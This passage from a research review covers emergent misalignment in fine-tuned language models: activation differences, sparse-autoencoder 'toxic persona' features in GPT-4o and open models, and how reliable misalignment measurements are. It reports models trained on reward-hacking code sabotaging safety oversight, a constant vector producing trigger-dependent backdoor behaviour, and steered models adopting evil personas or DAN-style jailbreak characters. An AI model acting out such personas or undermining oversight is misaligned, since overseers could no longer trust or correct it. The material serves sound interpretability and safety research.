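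They take this as evidence against the idea that a misaligned model has adopted an evil persona. When they told four models without the fine-tuning to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced almost the same pattern as the fine-tuning, so the argument doesn't hold for every model.

The shifts in activations also vary between prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded how fine-tuning shifted the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on training prompts and on unrelated ones. In the middle layer they tested, adding the average shift from the training prompts moved activations on the unrelated prompts closer to their fine-tuned values. There were exceptions in the last layer. To reconstruct the individual shifts with a cosine similarity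 of 0.7 to 0.9, they needed the average plus 128 further directions, which is far more than one but few compared with the thousands available. This suggests that a shared vector explains part of the change but leaves plenty of variation between prompts.

Directions transfer even less well between model families. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families on insecure code. Syed then counted how many of each model's answers to 115 ordinary questions contained code, a much narrower symptom than misalignment. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51, while random directions changed it by at most two in three of the four models. Syed also fitted linear maps to translate directions from one family to another. In six of twelve pairings,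 the translated directions reduced the count by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length often did about as well, so the reductions can't be attributed to a misalignment direction that the families share.

### Reading the training data from activation differences

If fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector, some trace of it should show up on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They ran each sample through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference at each position j, in the middle layer:

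δⱼ = mean(h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

This is a simple form of model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. To interpret δⱼ, they used two methods that convert a vector into a list of related tokens. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δⱼ.

They applied the method to 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known peculiarity so that researchers can study it. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Depending on the type of organism and the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position related to the fine-tuning data. For the cat model, these tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data had contained no words. Steering also reproduced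 the style of the data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice produced text about tripling the risk.

To check that they weren't reading too much into such examples, Minder and colleagues gave the token lists and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model, which was given the correct purpose, graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the conclusion captured the general idea, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

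| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without activation differences had ten times as many questions and still did much worse. For misaligned models, though, an agent could get a grade of 2 by identifying only the topic of the training data or the fact that it contained bad advice, without noticing that the model had become broadly misaligned.

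Training could leave such a mark because, if every example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along δⱼ with the original model's. In all three models they tried, this made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the added vector is a form of overfitting. In Gemma, the effect on ordinary text was no different from that for control directions.

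In a later study, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of the activation differences included the secret word for most of the models that were hiding one. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so much of the trace was in activations that don't depend on what the user asks. The method did worse than the best existing techniques at identifying emergent misalignment.

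### How far the simple picture extends

The traces are much fainter after broader training. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and styles, and partly readable traces in models adapted to a field such as medicine. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten on the topic made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general idea of the fine-tuning. But the models, especially the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may be fainter partly because the models learned less.

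Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of that ambiguity by adjusting the training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates. They built 61 models with about a billion parameters each, using seven training methods for each behaviour. Some models stated false facts about baking as true, some favoured Italian food and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The models still differed widely in how easily the researchers could detect the behaviour from activations.

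When behaviour was matched, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data no longer reliably hid the trace. One test used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across eight comparisons, mixing made the oracles clearly less accurate in two, clearly more accurate in two, and made little difference in four.

Behaviours were often hardest to identify in models trained by the most realistic method. For this method, Szablewski and colleagues altered some of the preference data to fit the behaviour, then reran the DPO stage of OLMo 2's original training. These models came last or next to last in nearly every test with steering or activation oracles. Models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model's answers were also difficult. The oracles identified the behaviour in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained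 by the seven methods. The models were small and the behaviours harmless, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems. But the results give good reason to doubt that a method that works on a narrowly fine-tuned model will work as well on a product trained in many stages.

Even when a suitable constant vector exists, averaging activation differences may not find it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B gives in to misleading cues in multiple-choice questions after SFT. Adding the average shift SFT caused on questions without cues made the original model give in 87 to 88% of the time, compared with 17 to 18% for a random vector. The average shift on other kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first, but raised the rate only to 28%. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in image generators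 trained with reinforcement learning, adding the average change failed to reproduce most of the improvement in rendering text. A constant vector fitted by training recovered far more, and nearly all its benefit came from the part perpendicular to the average.

Conditional behaviour is harder to account for, although a constant vector can produce more of it than one might expect. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and it was right on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The likely explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier tokens. How much it draws from each depends on the product of its own query with the earlier token's key k. Leaving out normalisation, adding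 u changes that product to

(W_Q(h + u)) · k = (W_Q h) · k + (W_Q u) · k

The last term can be large for the trigger's key and small for other keys, and then u matters only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working, which supports this account. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor, so the result is about following a rule, not out-of-context reasoning.

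Because the added vector is the same for every input, this mechanism relies on later layers to make its effect depend on the input. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning in language models, found that fixed vectors performed worse when added in the upper layers, where little processing remains. Performance in those layers recovered when the added vector could vary with the token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that in mathematics, constant vectors trained by reinforcement learning came close to full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. LoRA, which can vary what it adds with the input, closed most of the remaining gap.

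## The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning gives a direction, but the direction has no label and may mix several concepts that the training strengthened together. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate those concepts in GPT-4o. The feature that most influenced misalignment responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

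### The training sets

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code and on eight kinds of advice: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each kind of advice, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions and answered each one three times, once correctly, once with obvious errors and once with subtle errors. The 6,000 coding requests had only secure and insecure answers.

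One user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer suggests drinking water, using a saline spray and seeing a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body adapts. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin to thin the blood, which sounds medically informed but would make the bleeding worse.

Each training run used one dataset and updated all of GPT-4o's weights, not just a LoRA. The researchers then asked each model 44 questions and had a GPT-4o grader rate each answer from 1 to 5 for malice. Answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. They resampled refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers, so these scores aren't comparable with rates from the standard eight questions. Models trained on correct answers scored zero. The insecure-code model scored 17.7%, and the model trained on subtly wrong health advice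 scored 61.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute that gap to how they generated the advice, not to anything special about code.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any chat training. They expected the concepts that shape a model's generalisation to form during pretraining. The SAE had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at any token. They applied it, unchanged, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning:

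1. Run both models on the 44 test questions, average each feature's activation over the tokens, and subtract the earlier average from the later one.
2. Average these increases over nine misaligned models, the one trained on insecure code and the eight trained on obviously wrong advice. Rank the features by the result. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. Take the top 1,000 features and add each one's direction to the original GPT-4o, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
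4. For each of these, try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and choose the highest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
5. Subtract each of the ten from the misaligned models and check whether misalignment falls.
6. Read the text that activates each feature most.

A large rise in activation was a poor guide to influence. Nine features rose more than #10, and none of them made the final ten. These five had the strongest effects:

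| Feature | Text that activates it most | Misaligned answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | quotes from morally questionable characters | 57% |
| #89, sarcastic advice | long passages of sarcastically bad advice | 43% |
| #31, satire | sarcasm in reported speech | 38% |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 23% |
| #340, "what not to do" | sarcastic inversions of common sense | 15% |

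The other five features reached only 6 to 9%, and GPT-4o without steering scored 0%.

### Villains and satirists

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, quotes some of the passages that activate #10 most strongly. In one, German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd in a market square. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction schemes to trap Harry into marriage.

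In chat logs, the feature responds most to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, and to text that users have flagged as offensive. It is especially active on jailbreaks that give the model a lawless character to play. The feature's peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak of this kind than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. They conclude that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

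The sarcasm features also make sense given the training data, because obviously wrong advice reads like satire. Models trained on such advice showed more activity in #31 and #55 and gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, which responds to understatement. The features are related but distinct, with cosine similarities of 0.19 to 0.33 among #89, #31 and #55, and no higher than 0.20 between any of those three and #10.

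### Steering in both directions

Wang and colleagues added #10 to GPT-4o and also subtracted it from the misaligned models. According to OpenAI, subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice. The 1,000 candidates also serve as a rough control, since all of them had become more active during fine-tuning but only a few produced much misalignment when added to GPT-4o.

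Soligo and colleagues suppressed misalignment about as well with a difference of means, so the SAE's main contribution is explaining what the direction represents. That explanation is incomplete, because on a wider set of 179 prompts no single feature reproduced the mix of behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models. Adding #10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts 54% of the time but caused no factual errors, while adding #31 caused factual errors 22% of the time. The advice-trained models tested on these prompts made factual errors 61 to 92% of the time.

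Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop responds to clear explanatory writing and is the most active feature on the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that reduced misalignment when restored also made the answers less coherent.

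This looks like a better remedy than subtracting #10, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers selected the assistant features for how well they realign a misaligned model, and #10 for how well it misaligns an ordinary one. Subtracting the assistant features from the original GPT-4o often did little, which suggests that losing the assistant character isn't enough to make a model malicious. Giordani's view that narrow training erodes earlier training therefore seems partly right, because the training weakens the assistant character but also strengthens a malicious one.

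### Why bad advice would strengthen a persona

Wang and colleagues propose the following mechanism. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by and about many sorts of people, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice then favours any change that makes bad advice more probable, including strengthening a malicious character. Since the model associates that character with much more than bad advice, its answers to unrelated questions change too.

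They tested part of this explanation without fine-tuning by adding #10 to the original GPT-4o and measuring the training loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening this feature alone therefore achieves part of the loss reduction that fine-tuning on bad advice produces.

A developer could take the same measurement before training and use it as a forecast. Wang and colleagues scored how well the change in loss distinguished wrong advice from correct advice, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The score was 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over whole datasets. These results are moderately good, since a random ranking's score equals the share of wrong examples, which would be about two thirds if every dataset counted equally. However, the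 researchers had found the feature by first training misaligned models, and they did not compare the method with simply asking a language model to judge whether the advice is correct.

Reinforcement learning experiments also support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice or insecure code. The model became misaligned in several of these runs, although the reward is a single number and gives the model no malicious text to imitate. That would be easier to explain if the model already had a malicious character to draw on. In its written reasoning, the trained model also mentioned playing a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", more often than the original o3-mini did. These mentions appeared in fewer than one in ten samples of reasoning, so they illustrate the explanation without proving it.

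### Early detection in mixed data

The rise in #10 after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. A single test question was enough to classify a model accurately. But there were only about 26 datasets, every model started from GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to choose the feature. The eight models trained on subtly wrong advice were not used to choose it, so they are a fairer test, though their training data covered the same subjects. The features also worked less well when the researchers replaced the test questions with ordinary instructions.

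A more useful test is whether the feature reveals a problem that the 44 questions miss. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, varied the share of bad ones, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each mixture:

| Bad examples in the mixture | Misalignment with insecure code | Misalignment with subtly wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
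| 75% | 0.7% | 30.5% |
| 100% | 17.7% | 61.5% |

Clear misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and when 75% was bad for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%. The sarcasm features were less useful because their activity changed smoothly with the mixture but did not always rise.

Wang and colleagues took these readings from models that had already trained on the mixtures, so a developer who wanted the same warning would have to run the training, then compare activations from before and after. The detection is early only in the sense that it works at a smaller share of bad data. A model trained on 5% insecure code won't become more misaligned later unless someone trains it further.

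A raised feature is also hard to interpret in a model that passes the test. It could be a harmless trace of the bad examples, or it could reflect behaviour that the 44 questions don't bring out. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data, for example, behaved badly only when the prompt resembled the insecure code. In a broader set of tests, as the share of insecure code grew, the model began to write vulnerable code slightly before it misbehaved in other ways. So checking whether the model writes insecure code might give a developer some of the same warning without an SAE.

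Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, gives a clearer case of the feature picking up something the main test missed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, for instance by skipping or altering the tests their code had to pass. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 questions, yet #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that it did behave worse:

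| Behaviour | Trained on cheating | Trained on honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that required tools it didn't have | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Sabotaging safety oversight | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Inventing facts about events after its training | 8.3% | 4.3% |

Feature #10 signalled that something was wrong but didn't identify the specific problem. Adding it to the ordinary model increased sabotage and invented facts but not false confidence about tools. When Wang and colleagues repeated the diffing procedure with questions about these behaviours, they found a feature for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. These affected some of the behaviours more strongly than #10 did.

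The feature was mostly inactive after training on flawed material written by people, such as vulnerable functions from public code repositories and wrong solutions to maths problems. Some models trained on this material gave answers that the grader rated as misaligned, but these models were also incoherent, and models trained on good human answers behaved similarly. Among checkpoints that were coherent enough to use, misalignment stayed below 1%, so the feature's inactivity may have accurately reflected how little misalignment there was. But the evidence that the feature gives early warning of misalignment comes from training on data written by a language model, most of it deliberately wrong.

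### Searching without a misalignment test

The diffing procedure begins with questions known to reveal the misbehaviour, which a developer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the text behind the top 100 features would have come across all four.

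This version still compares the original model with the fine-tuned one, so it can't screen data before training. It also replaces only the ranking step. To find out which of the 100 features affect behaviour, the developer would have to steer the model with them and know what to look for in the answers. Two of the final ten features ranked outside the top 1,000 by this method.

Wang and colleagues say their case was easy in several ways. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a model could grade it, and it appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely among the model's largest changes, and an SAE trained on the base model still suited the fine-tuned model's activations. Longer or broader training could make the relevant features hard to find among many harmless changes and might require other tools.

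### Realigning the model

Misalignment in these models was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model further on correct answers, using four per step. After 35 steps on secure code, its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1%, with the remaining 0.1% coming from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, it fell to 0.5%, although the new data had nothing to do with code.

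The unrelated data seems to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the original training. The model realigned with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the model realigned with secure code. Its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. Every measure of other behaviours, such as deception about tools, improved, though some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that brief fine-tuning can correct misalignment in general.

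### Attribution instead of activation differences

Steering takes too much compute to try on all 2.1 million features, so a feature that has a strong influence but whose activation rises only a little may never reach the steering stage. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses this problem in OpenAI's method by choosing features according to their estimated effect on the model's answers. This approach needs only the misaligned model, not the version before fine-tuning.

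Take a prompt and one of the model's answers to it. Let L be the loss on that answer, h the activation at a token of the prompt, and h̄ the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g gives the change in L for a small change in h. For a feature with direction dᵢ,

attribution = −(g · dᵢ)((h − h̄) · dᵢ)

This approximates how much less probable the answer would be, measured by the increase in L, if the feature were only as strong as usual.

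Suppose the activation projects onto a feature's direction at 5, compared with an average of 2, and each unit lowers the loss on a harmful answer by 0.1. The attribution for that answer is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If each unit raises the loss on a harmless answer to the same prompt by 0.02, the attribution for the harmless answer is −0.06. The difference, 0.36, estimates how much the feature pushes the model towards the harmful answer. A feature at its average strength scores zero, even if the answer is very sensitive to it. The approximation becomes unreliable if the gradient changes much between the average projection and the actual one.

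Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over 35 pairs of harmful and harmless answers from a model trained on bad health advice. They then steered with the 100 highest-scoring features and, for comparison, with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the misalignment rate, and their average effect was larger. They found the same using 148 pairs of answers for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

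The same feature had the highest attribution score in both models. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Adding this "provocative" feature to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Either problem could therefore set off an alarm based on this feature. Attribution traces an answer only to features inside the model, so finding the training examples that strengthened those features requires a separate method.

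## Persona features in four open models and the web text behind them

Outside researchers cannot read GPT-4o's activations, so they have to look for similar persona features in models with public weights. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and looked for SAE features whose directions matched the change in activations. In Llama, one such feature responds to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an evil character called DAN, and another responds to text about emotional manipulation and abusive relationships. Setting ten of these features to zero in a single layer lowered each model's misalignment rate, though not to zero.

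The researchers were puzzled that many of the same features also grew stronger, though by less, in a model trained on good medical advice. Part of a feature's rise may therefore come from fine-tuning on any medical advice, good or bad.

Vetter and colleagues designed their study to remove that part. They followed the diffing procedure of Wang and colleagues, but compared each model trained on bad advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes common to both cancel out. They did this for medicine, law and computer security in four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, and those trained on good advice did so at most 0.42% of the time.

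### Steering with hand-picked features

For each subject, the researchers listed the 200 features that bad advice had strengthened most and the 200 it had weakened most. Most had no obvious link to alignment and responded to things like conversation layout or a particular token. The researchers read machine-written descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or refusal. They then steered an aligned model with each feature and recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced within the usual 10% limit on incoherent answers.

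Of the 126 features they picked, 25 produced misalignment, or about 20%:

| Model | Features picked | Features that worked | What the strongest one responds to | Best rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | moralising about gender roles | 35.0% | 27.5% |
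| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | arguments that the end justifies the means | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Adding it made Gemma 3 call itself a "harmful assistant" and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a note that they were hypothetical. Other features produced other kinds of misbehaviour. One in Gemma 2, which activates on grand villainous declarations, made the model write "One world, one people, all worshipping me."

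Three of the four Llama features that worked, and one of the Qwen features, were also on the lists Arditi and Chen had published. The two teams selected features differently, which makes the overlap more convincing. But they used the same SAEs, so the overlap doesn't show that a newly trained SAE would contain the same features.

As a baseline, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same lists of strongly shifted features. The best coherent rate averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. For the hand-picked features, it averaged 4.6% in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen. These averages are low because most of the hand-picked features had no effect either. They don't report averages for Gemma 3, the largest model and the source of the 62%. The random features had also shifted a lot during fine-tuning, so a large shift isn't enough to make a feature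 cause misalignment.

The size of the shift also didn't show which of the hand-picked features would produce misaligned answers. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth or fifth largest increase in every subject, but adding it produced at most 10.4% misaligned answers. The feature for moralising about gender ranked 32nd, 130th and 166th and produced 35%. The features' descriptions were a much better guide than their rankings. A weak relationship between shift size and misalignment could still exist across the whole dictionary, because the study steered only with features near the top or bottom of the lists.

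Subtracting features from misaligned models showed which features their misalignment depended on, and these weren't always the ones that caused the most misalignment when added. Two Gemma 2 features each produced about 35% misalignment when added. Subtracting the one for villainous declarations cut misalignment to below 1% in all three subjects, while subtracting the one for gender left it at 10 to 15%. In Gemma 3, a feature for science-fiction scenarios about AI and space colonies produced only 4.4% misalignment when added, but subtracting it cut misalignment from 35.0% to 4.2%.

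Restoring features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment, as OpenAI had found with assistant features in GPT-4o. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant lowered misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

### Ranking a million web pages

The features existed before the fine-tuning, so the models presumably learned them from pretraining text. The four models' pretraining data isn't public, so Vetter and colleagues substituted one million web documents from the data mix for the open model OLMo 3, divided equally among 24 topics. They ran each document through a model. For each of 23 of the features that had caused misalignment, they averaged the feature's activation over all the document's tokens and ranked the documents by that average. Scanning the documents took about eight days for Gemma 3.

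The top 1,000 documents for a feature usually had a recognisable theme. Many described villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Others concerned domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts by people who had suffered abuse. The top documents for jailbreak features were about getting round restrictions. Those for sarcasm features were mocking or cynical, and their subjects varied so much that, for some features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the documents. Blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral questions were common throughout.

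An abuse survivor's story and an abuser's boast can score equally high on such a list, because the feature responds to the subject and the language, whoever is speaking and for whatever purpose. The ranking is also only a correlation. It identifies the kind of text that activates a feature, and the model may have learned the feature from something else. Removing such documents before pretraining would be a direct test, but the researchers could not afford it. (In a different setting, filtering OLMo 3's post-training data left some ordinary assistant behaviours in place.)

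They did test whether the documents would strengthen the features again. For each feature, they fine-tuned the model on the feature's top 1,000 documents, each presented as the answer to a generic request such as "Tell me about this". The feature grew stronger in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 that grew most. The activation score therefore predicted changes inside the model well.

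### Training on the retrieved text

A forecast of behaviour is harder. For three of the features, one each in Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, Vetter and colleagues built training sets in these steps:

1. Take the 50,000 documents with the highest activation.
2. Filter out poor text, and have a language model score the rest for quality and for misaligned content.
3. Have a language model write a user prompt that each document could plausibly answer.
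4. Score the resulting pairs again and keep the best 1,000.
5. Make two versions. In the reformatted version, GPT-4o-mini removes web clutter but keeps the author's content, tone and meaning. In the synthetic version, it uses the document only as a starting point and writes a new question and answer.

The reformatted documents did not produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Gentler training kept the answers coherent in some runs, but misalignment fell below 1%. The raw documents did worse, and models trained on them often replied with text that resembled a web page.

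Because garbled answers stay in the denominator, these rates could understate misalignment in a badly damaged model. In one Gemma 2 run, 2.3% of answers were misaligned and 73.3% were incoherent, so nearly 9% of the coherent answers were misaligned. But the same figure was about 11% after training on random web documents in the same way. The damage seems to come from training a chat model on web text, regardless of the text's topic.

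The synthetic pairs had a clearer effect. After training on them, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers 9.6% of the time. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time when trained on pairs made from Gemma 3's documents. Both misalignment rates are far below the 35% that Gemma 3 reached after training on bad medical advice.

In Gemma 3, synthetic pairs made from the selected documents produced 10.4% misalignment, compared with 4.0% for pairs made from random documents. In Gemma 2, the rates were 6.3% and 3.8%. Across four comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected documents (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The selected documents produced more misalignment in all four, though only the largest difference was statistically significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the interval is too narrow, because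 the calculation treats many samples from eight questions and a single training run as independent.

The comparison has another weakness. Language models picked the 1,000 selected pairs from a much larger pool, partly for being misaligned, while the random set started with 1,100 documents and apparently used all of them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the language models' choices and not the SAE feature. Having the same models pick the worst 1,000 of 50,000 random documents would separate these two effects. It would also show whether activation scores add anything to having a model read the data.

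The experiment does show that text can activate a misalignment feature, and strengthen it through training, without making the model misbehave. Whether the model misbehaved depended on whether the content was presented as something an assistant might say. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than teaching the model a new one. On this view, training on an answer written in a villainous spirit links the villain to the assistant, which training on a blog post about a villain doesn't do. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of model-written text matters more, because they had no answers written by people specifically for the purpose.

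*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the emphasis on form. Its experiments put the same harmful text in a model's prompt, without any training, either as a demonstration of how to answer or as a document. The rate of broad misalignment differed between the two.

Activation scores are thus most informative for predicting what data teaches when every example has the same form, for example when comparing two sets of chat responses. A cut-off chosen on chat responses could wrongly flag many articles or stories.

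### How early persona directions form

A second line of evidence that these directions come from pretraining uses persona vectors rather than SAEs. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. A model at this stage continues text but can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They kept the coherent continuations that showed the intended character and took the usual difference of means. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

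The method first produced usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form sooner, but earlier checkpoints couldn't write well enough to supply the examples needed to find them. The evil vector was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, though SFT weakened the effect for rudeness and DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

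A trait has no single correct direction. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, and vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another. All of them still steered the model towards evil. If two directions have a similarity of 0.3, moving an activation 10 units along one raises its projection onto the other by 3. Two researchers whose vectors steer equally well could therefore get quite different scores for the same dataset.

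### How far to trust the misalignment rates

All the rates from Vetter and colleagues come from the standard eight questions, with 30 answers to each and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Position* criticises this kind of test because the question set is small and the judge's instructions begin with a warning that the model might be harmful, which could influence the scores. The paper also rescores existing answers to measure how much the scoring method matters. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, produced 32.7% under either rule. For the model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences, changing the judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%.

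Another objection is that harmless data can produce similar rates. Training on 200 correct answers that mentioned excrement gave a rate of 4.5%, about the same as the 4.0% from an earlier experiment with insecure code. A rate of 5% may therefore reflect little more than odd training data.

Good data doesn't have this effect, judging by the rates of 0.42% or less after training on good advice. Domingues and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, with 3,202 test items, eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

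Rao and colleagues raise doubts about internal evidence as well. Earlier work had reported that LoRA weights change direction abruptly when a model becomes misaligned. When Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, they saw a jump at around step 200 that did not coincide with any change in behaviour, and the weights kept changing direction whether the model's behaviour was improving or worsening. They conclude that published demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is absent. Their internal measurements are of weights, so they don't bear directly on SAE features.

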